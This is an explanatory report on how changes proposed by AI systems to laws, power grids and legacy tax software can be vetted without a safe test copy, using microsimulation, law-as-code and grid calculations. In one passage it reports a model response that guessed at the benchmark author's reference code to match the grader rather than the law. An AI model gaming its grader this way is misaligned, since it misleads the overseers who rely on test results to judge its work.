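# Vetting AI-proposed changes to systems that have no safe testing environment

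## What a testing environment does and why some systems lack one

A staging environment is a separate copy of a system in which engineers can try a change and let it fail without harming anyone. Software companies routinely use one. For example, a new version of a shopping site runs on test machines with invented customers and orders before it replaces the live system, which is the version real customers use. Some live systems that whole populations depend on have no such copy, or only a poor one. These include the law, the electricity grid, and the decades-old software that collects taxes and pays pensions.

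Lawmakers, grid engineers and government programmers have had to change these systems anyway, so they have developed ways to check a change without a full test. AI systems now propose changes to all three kinds of system, often many at once, which makes checking harder in some respects and easier in others.

### What a staging environment provides

An essay from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, traces the idea of a testing environment to the scientific laboratory, which it says offers "realistic feedback in isolation". A test copy behaves as the live system would, so a result in the test predicts a result in use. The copy is also cut off from the world, so a failure there does no harm. In practice, being able to repeat a test matters as much. An engineer who sees a test fail can reset the copy to the same starting state, change one thing and run it again, perhaps a hundred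 times in an afternoon.

All this rests on four assumptions listed in the essay: the system has a clear boundary, engineers can describe and replicate that boundary, the system is deterministic (the same input gives the same output), and engineers can record and replicate its state. These assumptions are already hard to meet in large commercial systems. Their state is spread across databases, temporary stores and users' devices, and two versions may run side by side during an update. The essay's author knows of no company that has accurately replicated the outside services, static data and network layout around its software, so even an ordinary staging environment is an approximation.

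Realism and isolation also conflict. For example, a test copy of a program that bills credit cards is harmless only if it doesn't bill real cards, but then it leaves out the program's main function.

A tester also needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine what the correct output is. Without one, a tester who runs a copy of the system can see that it produces output but not whether the output is correct. Vals AI's *Code Migration*, a benchmark in which AI models rewrite working programs in another language, uses a simple oracle, the original program's behavior. A grader checks the rewritten version against a set of behavior tests that the model never sees.

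### Legal codes

A law works by changing what people do, and people respond only when it is in force. When England began taxing houses by their number of windows in 1696, owners bricked windows up. Nobody would have done so for a draft of the tax, so a trial on paper that counted the existing windows would have overstated the revenue. Judges also mostly rule on disputes that arise under a law in force, so an ambiguous clause can stay ambiguous until someone has a reason to sue.

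Faulty rules can also cause harm. ProPublica points out that the US Department of Transportation's rules keep airplanes in the sky and gas pipelines from exploding. And a legislature cannot return the country to the way it was before a law took effect and try a different wording.

Partial copies do exist. A finance ministry can run a microsimulation, which applies the old and new rules to records of individual households or firms and adds up the differences. This reproduces a rule's arithmetic well, but it holds everyone's behavior fixed unless the modelers add assumptions about how people will respond. A government can also run a pilot scheme in a few towns. People in a pilot do respond, but they may know that it will end, and a scheme that small has little effect on national wages and prices. Or an agency can publish a draft rule for comment. Lawyers for the affected companies will search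 the draft for gaps, but they may not report the ones that benefit their clients.

The law also lacks an agreed oracle, which is the standard a tester uses to decide whether a result is correct. Two economists may accept every predicted effect of a benefit cut and still disagree about whether those effects count as a fault.

### Power grids

A transmission grid is a single interconnected system that runs continuously. Current spreads over every available path between power stations and users, so when an operator disconnects a line, its flow shifts immediately to other lines, some of them far away. Operators cannot shut the grid down to test a change, and no one has built a duplicate they could use instead.

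Operators monitor how heavily each line is loaded relative to its limit. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains that a line with a loading ratio close to one is near its thermal limit, and that a persistent overload may disconnect it. The flow then shifts to neighboring lines, which may overload in turn. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, warn that a congested line can set off a cascade that ends in a large-scale blackout. Operators therefore aim for N-1 security, meaning the grid stays within its limits after the loss of any single component. A live experiment that used up this margin would put everyone on the grid at risk. Operators also can't test two switching plans under identical conditions, because demand, wind and sunshine change from hour to hour.

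The power grid has a good oracle, or way to judge whether a test has passed, because its thermal and voltage limits are numbers and engineers largely agree on what counts as a breach. But they have no safe place to test changes against those limits, so they build models. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, has a simulator with 18 operator consoles, according to its chief executive, Mainzer (2025), in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*. NREL, a US national laboratory, has described an AI assistant that tests its suggestions on "digital twins", physics-based computer models of a grid, before a human operator decides.

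People can rehearse well on such a simulator, but it reproduces equipment only as accurately as its data allow. If a technician set a protective relay wrongly years ago and the records show the correct setting, the relay works in the model but fails in the substation. Adding detail also takes more computing time. *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (2025) notes that the number of possible switching actions makes computation difficult for decision tools even when they use simplified, linear power-flow equations. Accounting for system stability and for uncertainty about demand, generation and faults takes still more computation, so developers have a reason to leave these out of a tool that must answer quickly.

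### Old government software

The hard part of copying government software is reproducing everything around the code. Agencies can copy the code itself perfectly and run a test version on spare machines, which is why government software looks like the easiest of the three to copy.

The rules inside these systems are often undocumented. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government, asked 24 agencies which systems they most needed to modernize and scored the 69 they named. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) lists the 11 worst. They are 23 to 60 years old, and eight use outdated programming languages. Both Treasury systems on the list use assembly code and COBOL, a language from around 1960 that fewer and fewer people can maintain. Upgrading such a system often means sifting through millions of lines of code to learn how particular functions work, which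 one consultant who does this work compared to archaeology in an interview with Insurance Journal (2025).

Reviewers usually judge a rewritten program by whether its output matches the old program's. This standard is weak because the old program may be wrong, and a reviewer who finds an odd result cannot always tell a bug from a deliberate rule that nobody wrote down.

Live data is another obstacle. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* describes a system that more than 60,000 employees of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, use every day and that posts their updates back to taxpayers' master files. A copy of those files starts to go out of date as soon as someone makes it, and it puts confidential tax records in a second place. Invented records avoid the confidentiality problem, but they contain only the odd cases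 their inventors thought of, and decades of real records contain many more.

Links to other systems also limit what a test copy can show. The National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* quotes GAO's statement that many IRS processes depend, directly or indirectly, on the output of one system. Other links are between agencies. For example, the Social Security Administration processes employers' wage reports and passes the data to the IRS. A test copy can produce a file in the right format for another agency, but it cannot show how that agency's own aging software will handle the contents.

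These systems can still be replaced. The US health department has replaced a COBOL payroll system despite limited documentation and decades-old business logic, according to the Global Payroll Association's *HHS’s legacy COBOL payroll system replaced* (2026).

### Four substitutes

Where no faithful copy exists, reviewers fall back on four methods, and each answers a narrower question than a full test would.

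- Simulation computes the effects of a change on a model of the system. What would happen?
- Shadow deployment, or parallel running, feeds real inputs to the new version beside the old one while only the old one's outputs take effect. Does the new version match?
- Staged rollout puts a change into effect for a small part of the system first and extends it if no harm appears. Does harm appear at small scale?
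- Reversibility analysis works out beforehand whether anyone could reverse the change and its effects, how fast and at what cost. Can it be undone?

These methods work better for some of the three systems than for others. Shadow deployment suits software because two programs can read the same tax return. An agency can also calculate a benefit under both the existing rule and a proposed one, but the comparison can't show how people would change their behavior if the new rule took effect, which is usually the main uncertainty. A grid can have only one configuration at a time, so an alternative switching plan can run alongside it only in a model.

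### What an AI proposer changes

An AI-proposed change is a specific alteration that an AI system wrote, selected or recommended for a live system, no matter who approves it, including a minister or an operator.

AI is already being used or considered for all three systems. The Department of Transportation has planned to draft federal rules with Google's Gemini, and its general counsel said each draft should take no more than twenty minutes, according to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool used in a grid control room that recommends ways to prevent congestion over the next 24 hours and leaves the decision to the operators. IRS leaders have wanted to use generative AI to convert old code into modern languages, but Government Executive (2026) reported that GAO was still waiting for details of the agency's new plan more than a year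 later.

AI-proposed changes differ from human ones most obviously in number. If n changes arrive in a year, a fraction p of them are harmful, and vetting catches a fraction c of the harmful ones, then np(1 − c) harmful changes get through. For illustration, if p is 2% and c is 90%, one harmful change gets through per decade at fifty changes a year, and ten get through every year at five thousand. This optimistically assumes that reviewers are as careful with five thousand proposals as with fifty. Changes can also interact. For example, two switching actions that each keep a power grid within its limits can overload a line together. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of changes, because n changes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 changes make 190 pairs and 200 make 19,900.

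A second difference is how proposals originate. An engineer usually has some reason to expect a change to work before simulating it, so the simulation is a separate check. GridOptions, by contrast, starts by evaluating all possible actions by brute force and then passes the results through a series of filters, according to *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives*. When a search picks the option with the best simulated score, that score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search is more likely to pick options that the model overrates. The chosen option therefore tends to perform worse than predicted, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. This also happens when people search by hand, but software can search through far more options.

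Reviewers may also be unable to reconstruct the reasons for a proposal, which would help them know where to look. If an engineer reroutes power because a northern line will be out tomorrow, the reviewer can check the outage schedule. A controller that has learned by trial and error in a simulator may give no such reason, and *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* treats making such a controller's recommendations auditable as a separate challenge from making them effective. A language model will supply a reason on request, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe what led to the change. Moore and DelBene (2025), two members of Congress, raised a related worry in a letter asking the IRS how it would ensure that AI-generated code has no hidden errors that standard testing might miss. Reasons were also being lost before AI, since many of the people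 who wrote the COBOL have long since retired.

AI also helps a good deal with vetting. Anthropic's *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that about 50 agents running the company's Claude models scanned 466 million lines of the Canadian province's code in 20 hours, which the Alberta team thought might otherwise have taken six and a half years. The agents cited the file and line for each finding so that developers could verify it. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (Kalohia, 2026) reports a smaller gain, with analysis of 3.4 million lines going a little over three times faster.

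*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, introduced an AI tool for the California grid as strictly advisory. The tool now goes through more than 500 requests to take equipment out of service in under eight minutes each night, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro (2026), an executive of the company that built it. These figures measure speed, but a reviewer would also want to know how many faults the tool missed, which is much harder to establish.

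AI can write missing tests too. When an Alberta system had no automated tests to confirm that a patch was safe, Claude wrote the tests before the patch, and engineers reviewed every patch before release. The weak point is the tests' expected results, because a model that misreads an old rule can write the same misreading into both the test and the patch, and the patch will pass. One way around this is to take the expected results from the old program. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes the translation of a 40,000-line Fortran simulator that had no test suite. The company built a "parity harness" to check that the new code's numbers agreed with the old code's.

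## Simulating a proposed change to the law

A government can use microsimulation, the usual tool, to estimate what a benefit cut would save before any household loses money. Language models can now help by turning legal text into the code that a microsimulation runs and by simulating the people who live under the law.

### The arithmetic

A microsimulation starts from a file of household records, usually from a survey or from tax returns. Each record lists things like earnings, rent and the ages of any children. It also has a weight, which is the number of real households the record stands for. A survey of one household in a thousand starts with weights of about 1,000, and statisticians then raise the weights for kinds of household that rarely answer surveys. Modelers write the old rule and the new rule as code, run both on every record, multiply each difference by the record's weight and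 add up the results:

change in spending = Σ wᵢ × (new payment to household i − old payment to household i)

Suppose a benefit pays 3,000 a year to a household with no earnings and falls by 10% of the household's earnings. A bill would raise that withdrawal rate to 20%. The file has three records, with weights of 100, 50 and 20.

| Earnings | Households | Old benefit | New benefit | Change for the group |
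|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | −100,000 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 0 | −50,000 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bill saves 150,000. Households earning 20,000 would get nothing, because their withdrawal under the new rule would be 4,000, which is more than the benefit. The program also shows that each household in the first two groups loses 1,000, which is a tenth of the lower earners' income from work and a twentieth of the higher earners'.

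Mistakes at this stage are ordinary ones, such as a survey that is three years out of date, people under-reporting their earnings, or a programmer misreading the bill. An analyst can catch many of these by running the old rule alone and comparing its total with what the government actually paid last year. The new rule can't be checked this way because the government hasn't paid anything under it yet.

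### How people respond

The figure of 150,000 assumes that nobody changes their behavior. But households in the first group now keep 90 of every extra 100 they earn, and under the bill they would keep 80. If they cut their earnings to 9,000, each would receive 3,000 − 1,800 = 1,200 instead of 1,000. The saving from that group would drop from 100,000 to 80,000, and the total would drop to 130,000.

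Modelers usually add such responses with an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in earnings for each 1% change in the share of extra earnings that people keep. That share fell by 11%, from 90% to 80%, so a 10% fall in earnings implies an elasticity of 0.9, which is higher than most published estimates. With an elasticity of 0.25, the first group would earn about 9,720 and the bill would save about 144,000. The forecast therefore depends on an elasticity that the modeler takes from earlier research.

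The result also depends on borrowing the right elasticity. *A rich life cycle model of labor supply in Finland* (2025) notes that each elasticity describes one pathway for one group of people. For example, an estimate of how long people stay unemployed when benefits last longer does not show what happens when benefits are higher. In the example above, the bill weakens the first group's reason to earn more but strengthens the second group's, because households earning 20,000 no longer receive the benefit and so keep all of any extra earnings. The Finnish paper's approach simulates people's decisions over a whole working life, which captures more pathways and is likely to predict a larger effect on employment from the same reform. Two competent models can therefore predict different effects from the same bill, even with identical data.

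In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a deeper objection, now called the Lucas critique, that relationships estimated under old rules may not hold under new ones. An elasticity summarizes how people behaved under the rules of the time, given how they expected those rules to change. If people were used to governments reversing each benefit cut after an election, they may not have bothered to change their working hours, and the data would show a small response. A cut that everyone believes is permanent could produce a large one. The critique applies to any reform, but it matters more for unusual ones, and software that generates thousands of candidate rules will produce many that no country has tried.

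Researchers publish many more forecasts of people's behaviour than checks of those forecasts against what people then did. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh, 2026) reports one such check from the pandemic. It tested how well a conventional statistical model predicted changes in people's movements in the United Arab Emirates as restrictions tightened and loosened. The model was calibrated on data from April 2020 to March 2021 and tested on ten dates from October 2021 onwards. Its typical error was 6 percentage points for time at home and 70 for visits to workplaces. With so few test dates, the exact figures mean little, but an error of 70 points suggests that the earlier relationship between restrictions and workplace visits no longer held. One possible reason is that the country moved its weekend from Friday and Saturday to Saturday and Sunday in January 2022, while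 the model had been calibrated on the old working week.

### Writing the law as code

Programmers have mostly written the code for microsimulations by hand. OpenFisca, an open-source engine that began in France, lets governments and researchers write tax and benefit rules as formulas and apply them to households. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports that the developers of PolicyEngine, which does similar work for the United States, maintain several years of tax rules by hand and check them against TAXSIM, a long-established tax calculator.

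Catala is a programming language designed for statutes. Legislators tend to write a general rule and then add exceptions, and Catala code has the same structure. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes how it works. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If no exception applies and the general rule's condition is met, it returns the general result. If two or more exceptions apply, it reports a conflict error, and if nothing applies, it reports a gap.

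Suppose the benefit above exempted disabled people from withdrawal and also set a 30% rate for people under 25. A disabled 22-year-old meets both exceptions. Ordinary code would silently apply whichever exception the programmer had put first, while Catala reports the conflict so that someone can decide which should apply. Encoding the law this way has already exposed a fault in software for French family benefits, though accounts differ on which software had it. Heydari and Leowald place it in the benefit agency's production system. Bae writes that Catala matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca.

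Encoding can also expose conflicts in the statute itself. Section 121 of the US tax code lets homeowners exclude up to $250,000 of the profit on a home sale from tax, or $500,000 for a couple, with a reduced amount for people who have to move early. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) gives the example of a man who has lived in his own house since 1996, marries in January 1999 and sells a year later because his wife's place of work has changed. The couple can exclude $500,000 on one reading, but only $375,000 on another, which gives him $250,000 and her half of that. An Internal Revenue Service regulation has since adopted the second reading.

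When Yadamsuren and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find this conflict, it succeeded with one of three prompting strategies. A version in Prolog, a logic programming language, found it reliably. But the researchers already knew about the conflict and had encoded both readings, so a drafter can't infer from this how well the method finds conflicts nobody has noticed.

### Letting AI do the translation

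Encoding law by hand is slow. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) note in *Law and Order* that the US government's Direct File tax software took more than two years and cost $16 million. They had language models write the code instead, working from US tax forms and their instructions, which are more concrete than statutes. Their system turns each computed cell on a form into its own small function, runs the functions on tax returns from an open-source tax program, and compares every cell with the known answer. When a cell is wrong, the model rewrites its function from the official instruction, and this repeats until every cell matches. The researchers then tested the finished program on 51 returns that accountants had written separately and that the system had never seen.

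GPT-6 got 66% of the returns right when it calculated them directly with web search, and 100% with the full system. Most of that gain came from writing a program, because GPT-6's first attempt at one already scored 95% for tax year 2025 and 100% for 2024. The repair loop helped some weaker models a lot and others less. It raised GPT-5.5 from 17.5% to 95% for 2025, but the same model reached only 35% for 2024, mainly because it got the line that calculates refunds wrong.

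A score of 100% on 51 returns still leaves a lot of the program untested. The returns used for repair ran 44% of the program's branches, the alternative paths that the code can take, and the test returns ran 73%. The remaining branches include those for rare circumstances. Han and colleagues also took 50 cells written by another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and tried to prove that each would match the human-written version on every possible input. They succeeded for 43. In six of the other seven, the model's code was wrong. In the seventh, the human-written code was wrong, giving some widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000. Opus's code was therefore wrong in 12% of the 50 cells, even though its repaired programs had computed about 98% of cells correctly on the test returns. Some of its errors evidently affected only cases that the returns did not contain.

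For a bill, the harder problem is getting correct answers to test the program against. Han's system could learn from completed returns because the forms already existed. A new rule has no completed returns, so someone has to read the bill and work out the right answers, and the program's score then measures how closely it agrees with that person's reading.

Bae measured how much this can make a program look better than it is. Korean law gives advantages to small and medium-sized firms, and Bae wrote code to decide whether a listed company qualified in a given year. Bae checked the code's answers against 10,901 statements that 1,677 companies made in their annual reports for 2015 to 2023, each saying whether the company qualified. These statements are the companies' own judgments and can be wrong, but the companies made them without seeing Bae's reading of the law.

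Bae's rule agreed with the companies 89.1% of the time. The most instructive errors came from leaving out a transitional provision. When Korea changed its size test in 2015, an addendum let firms that had qualified under the old test keep their status through March 2018. A programmer who encodes only the main text of the law would miss the addendum and misclassify those firms. Without the addendum and a related limit on grace periods, Bae's rule agreed with the companies on 83–86% of cases for 2015 to 2017. Adding the addendum raised this to 89–90%.

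A language model that works from too little text can do much worse. For firms the addendum covered, the rules Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for 2015 matched the companies' statements 93.5% of the time when it had a fuller set of provisions, and 34.8% when it had a fixed list of the main ones. But extra text did not help every model. In the comparison Bae planned in advance, no way of selecting provisions was better across all four models, partly because some models had already learned the law or reached the same result by another route.

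The addendum is also ambiguous. Under it, the protected firms do not count as small for the law's ordinary three-year grace period, but it doesn't specify whether they can use that grace period once the protection ends. The two readings give different answers in 189 cases. The companies' statements fit Bae's reading (no grace period) in 130 of them and the other reading in 59. This is useful evidence of how the law worked in practice, but it can't establish what the provision means.

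For vetting, the most important result is the gap between the two answer keys. With a full set of provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote rules that agreed with Bae's own code on 98.9% of cases and with the companies on 89.0%. A reviewer who had only Bae's code to compare with would have thought the rules almost perfect. This is a common blind spot, an error that several checks miss for the same reason, and it gets worse if one AI system drafts a bill, encodes it and writes the expected answers. Another hazard is that an AI may try to match the grader instead of the law. Bae found one response with notes guessing at what "the benchmark author's reference code" looked like.

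### Searching for loopholes

Once a bill is written as code, a program can search it for arrangements that the drafters did not intend, as a hostile user would. Ordinary microsimulation does not do this, because it assumes that households do not change their behavior to exploit the rules. In the example, a self-employed household earns 10,000 a year and can delay its invoices. Under the old rule it receives 4,000 over two years, whether it declares 10,000 each year or 20,000 in one year and nothing in the next. Under the new rule it receives 2,000 if it declares 10,000 each year and 3,000 if it declares everything in one year, so the bill rewards moving income between years. A search over possible ways to report income would find this problem, but a model that uses only one year of records would miss it.

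Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a search of this kind for corporate tax. They encoded selected tax rules from several countries in Prolog and started the search from a US company that owned a patent. The program could create subsidiaries, license the patent and transfer it once. It favored short plans at first and gradually gave more weight to profitable ones. Revenue in each country was fixed, so every structure that reached all the markets earned the same amount before tax. If the law treated equivalent businesses alike, these structures' profits after tax would have been nearly the same too.

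The profits formed distinct steps, with some groups of structures doing clearly better than others. The researchers then counted which legal provisions the best structures relied on. Two Dutch provisions stood out, both part of the "Dutch sandwich", which multinational companies had used to avoid billions of dollars in tax. A legislature could test a bill the same way by adding its rules, running the search again and looking for a new step.

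The researchers already knew about this scheme and chose which provisions to encode, so the result is a rediscovery. The search can only combine moves that someone has programmed, so it would miss a new kind of contract invented by a tax adviser. Advisers can also run the same program, which gives a legislature a reason to run it before the bill passes.

### Simulating the people

Some researchers would like to replace an elasticity, which is a single number, with simulated people who read about a policy and decide what to do. The appeal, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on jobs, is that statistical estimates are tied to past institutions, while simulated agents can be placed under institutions that do not exist yet. If that worked, it would partly answer Lucas's criticism. The largest example the paper cites put 8.4 million agents in a model of New York City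 and compared their overall behavior with census and labor statistics. *LLM Economist* (2025) goes further and has one language model search for tax schedules for 100 simulated workers.

It is unclear how far language models avoid depending on past behavior, because they learned about people from text written under existing rules. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) adds that the people who wrote this text were an unusual group, since most people publish little.

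Koaik and colleagues, whose pandemic test appears above, built such a population in a typical way. They wrote personas with an age, a nationality, a job and an attitude to risk, in proportions that matched the Emirates. They gave a language model each persona, the date and the severity of restrictions, and asked how likely that person was to do things such as go to work or visit a park. They averaged the answers and fitted a line for each activity to convert the averages into the units of the phone-location data. Then they tested the result on later dates.

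Their simulated population had an average error of 25.8 points, against 32.5 for the statistical model. It did better on three of the six activities and worse on the rest. Its overall advantage came entirely from workplaces, where the statistical model had failed badly. Without workplaces, the average error was 29.4 points for the simulated population and 24.9 for the statistical model. The simulated population also had only ten personas. When Koaik and colleagues removed the step that fitted the answers to past data, the error rose to 78 points, and a new law has no past data on how people respond to it.

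Tests against randomized experiments are more informative, because an experiment shows what a policy changed. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes work by Ashokkumar and colleagues, who compared language models' predictions with a large set of social science experiments. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but systematically overstated their size. The paper recommends using such predictions only for rough magnitudes, for example to decide which interventions to test in a real trial.

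Most of those experiments took place online and measured attitudes. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used two field experiments that had raised COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden, which is closer to what a legislator wants to know. The simulated participants did much worse on these, failing to reproduce how the interventions had changed behavior even after training on related trials or on a pilot of the same trial. Adding them to the human data improved precision no more than a simple regression on four survey items.

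#### Too little variation

Simulated people are also too alike. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared language models' answers with those of real people in four public datasets. In three of them, the models' answers to a typical question had between 49% and 63% of the human spread, and in the fourth, a political survey, 99%. The models were fairly good at predicting which questions would get high average answers, but poor at predicting how a particular person would differ from that average. Guessing the average for everyone scored higher than the models did in all four datasets. Longer descriptions of each person did not fix this. Training on human answers widened the spread to 93% of the human level in one dataset, but made the model worse at telling individuals apart.

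If the 170 households in the benefit example were replaced with 170 copies of the average household, which earns about 16,470, the bill would appear to save 230,000 instead of 150,000, even though average earnings would be exactly right. The effect of a rule with a threshold depends on how many people are on each side of it, and a few strong responses can matter more than the typical one.

Other work mostly agrees. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most studies that measure variation find less among language-model agents than among humans. One suspected cause is training on human feedback, which narrows the range of a model's outputs, but according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), nobody has established this for simulated respondents. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* reports that agents built from a person's survey answers vary more than agents built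 from demographics alone. But a modeler with good survey data may not need a language model. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which a standard statistical method did as well as the best simulated respondents.

#### Believable and accurate

Many simulations have never been tested against the real world. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 papers on simulated societies and found that fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgments of whether the agents seemed believable. This is a weak check because language models are very good at seeming believable. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested a stricter standard, whether simulated responses statistically resemble human ones, and found that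 even this was a weak guide to whether a simulation gets an intervention's effect right. Matching New York's labor statistics is similarly limited evidence. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues more generally that a model can reproduce a known pattern for the wrong reasons, in which case it will mislead anyone who uses it to explore a new situation.

Letting agents talk to each other makes a simulation more realistic but not much more accurate. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) had language models predict which groups AI policies would help or harm, and several rounds of discussion between agents did not consistently improve the predictions. Agents adopted a proposed action 5.8% of the time without a partner's pitch, 35.5% with one, and 40.5% when the researchers merely listed the action as an option. If this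 holds more widely, simulated households may react to a tax break partly because the prompt mentions it, whereas many real households never hear of one.

#### A use in emergency planning

The best case for these simulated populations comes from a project in which nobody treated them as a forecast. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency planners, who cannot stage a real bomb threat to see what a crowd does. The planners rejected the first simulation, which modeled rumors spreading online, because they had no way to check it. They were more interested in a simulation of the graduation ceremony because they could watch the real one.

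Watching it showed that the simulation had wrongly left out family and friends, who made up more than half of the people there. The worst congestion formed where students went to find them. The researchers added families, increased the population to about 13,000 agents and checked with the planners that ordinary crowd movement now looked right. Then they simulated emergencies. Moving the volunteer coordinators made little difference, but opening an unused exit cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%. The planners adopted two of the three resulting proposals, both about training and procedures, and sent the proposal to open the exit for a feasibility review.

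The check covered only people leaving normally, so the 23% figure remains untested. But the planners did not need an exact figure to see that the exit was worth investigating, and correcting the simulation's errors made them state things they knew but had never written down. Graduation planners can watch the whole crowd in the same stadium every year, while people simulating a tax bill rarely have such conditions.

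*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes three conditions for any use of simulations in policy. First, officials should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings, because the historical data behind them may reflect past discrimination. Second, the people whom a simulation represents should help choose its scenarios and measures before anyone builds it. Third, someone should be accountable for each decision in the process, a party other than the one that commissioned the work should validate it, and affected people should have a formal way to object.

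Luo and colleagues also worry that accurate simulations could be misused. A good model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services or find the most effective way to drive them out. They ask developers to publish reports on who built a simulation, how they validated it and how officials have used it. This kind of consultation takes months, so it suits a few major bills better than a stream of AI-proposed amendments. Legislators reviewing the amendments would need to decide which ones deserve it.

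### Courts, enforcement and other statutes

Even if the simulated population were perfectly accurate, the simulation would apply the law as the programmer encoded it, and a court may read it differently. No Korean court or ministry has ruled on the disputed addendum. Modelers can simulate both readings of an ambiguous clause and report two figures, but only if someone has noticed the ambiguity. Some legal standards can't be encoded at all. Germany sets minimum numbers of certain operations for hospitals, and insurers can challenge a hospital's entitlement to perform them if they have "justified substantial doubts". A program can compare a hospital's numbers with the threshold, but it can't decide whether a doubt is justified. In Bae's data, the share of hospital sites below the threshold that kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64% over four years.

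The basic calculation also leaves out enforcement. Fratrič and colleagues distinguish revenue that a government loses because the law is flawed from revenue it loses because people do not comply. If the withdrawal rate in the example doubles, a household that hides 1,000 of earnings gains 200 instead of 100. Whether many households do so depends on how often the agency checks, which the bill may not specify. The calculation can also underestimate savings, because some people who qualify for a benefit never claim it, and more will go without it if the agency makes the new form harder to fill in.

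A bill's effects also depend on other statutes. Suppose a second bill lowers the maximum benefit from 3,000 to 2,000 and leaves the withdrawal rate at 10%. Like the first bill, it saves 150,000 on its own and leaves households earning 10,000 with a benefit of 1,000. If both bills pass, no household in the file receives any benefit. An analyst can discover this by simulating the bills together, but the simulation won't show effects that depend on laws nobody has encoded. For example, if a separate childcare law gives subsidies only to households that receive this benefit, households that lose the benefit will lose the subsidy as well.

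## Simulating a proposed change to a power grid

A power grid is easier to simulate than a tax in one respect, because electricity follows known equations, while taxpayers react to announcements and look for loopholes. A grid simulation can still mislead, because it starts from imperfect information about the grid and often leaves out some of the physics to save time. Control room operators rely on four linked calculations: state estimation, power flow, N-1 analysis and dynamic simulation.

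### Estimating the grid's present state

Instruments across the grid report power flows, voltages and switch positions to the control room every few seconds. Some readings are wrong, some arrive late, and readings from the two ends of a line rarely agree exactly. State estimation finds the set of voltages that fits all the readings best, usually by minimizing

Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here x is the state, meaning the size and timing of the voltage at every substation. Each zᵢ is a reading from one instrument, hᵢ(x) is what that instrument should show if x is right, and σᵢ is its typical error, so readings from more accurate instruments get more weight.

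Suppose three identical lines carry power from a power station to a city. Their meters read 99, 101 and 130 megawatts (MW), and a meter at the station reads 300 MW for the total. Identical lines carry equal shares, so the only unknown is the flow per line. If all four meters are equally reliable, the best fit is 102.5 MW per line. The third meter's reading differs from that fit by 27.5 MW, far more than any other meter's does. The software discards that reading, repeats the calculation and gets 100 MW per line.

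Estimators generally take switch positions as given. If the records show a switch closed when it is open, the software fits accurate readings to the wrong network, and every later calculation starts from that network. No readings exist yet for tomorrow, so planners use forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine, along with a list of the equipment that will be out for maintenance.

### Power flow

A power-flow calculation works out how much power each line will carry, given what power stations produce, what customers use and which switches are closed. The full version, AC power flow, covers both active and reactive power. Active power, measured in MW, does the useful work. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), moves back and forth between equipment during each cycle of the alternating current without doing any work. It largely determines voltage, which rises when an area has a surplus of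 it and falls when there is a shortage.

If we ignore resistance, the active power on a line between substations 1 and 2 is

P = (V₁V₂ / X) sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, X is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current), and θ₁ − θ₂ is how far one end's voltage wave runs ahead of the other's. Software solves these equations for a whole grid by guessing the voltages, measuring the mismatch and correcting the guess until everything balances. Sometimes it never balances. This can mean that the voltage would collapse in reality, or only that the first guess was poor.

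The fast alternative is the DC approximation, which takes its name from its resemblance to the equations for direct current. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, list its assumptions: small angle differences, uniform voltages, negligible resistance and no losses. With normal voltage counted as 1, the formula shrinks to

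P ≈ (θ₁ − θ₂) / X

This is about half a percent too high for an angle difference of 10 degrees and nearly 5% too high for 30 degrees. The equations are now linear, so a computer can solve them very quickly, and when a switch opens it can update an old solution instead of starting again.

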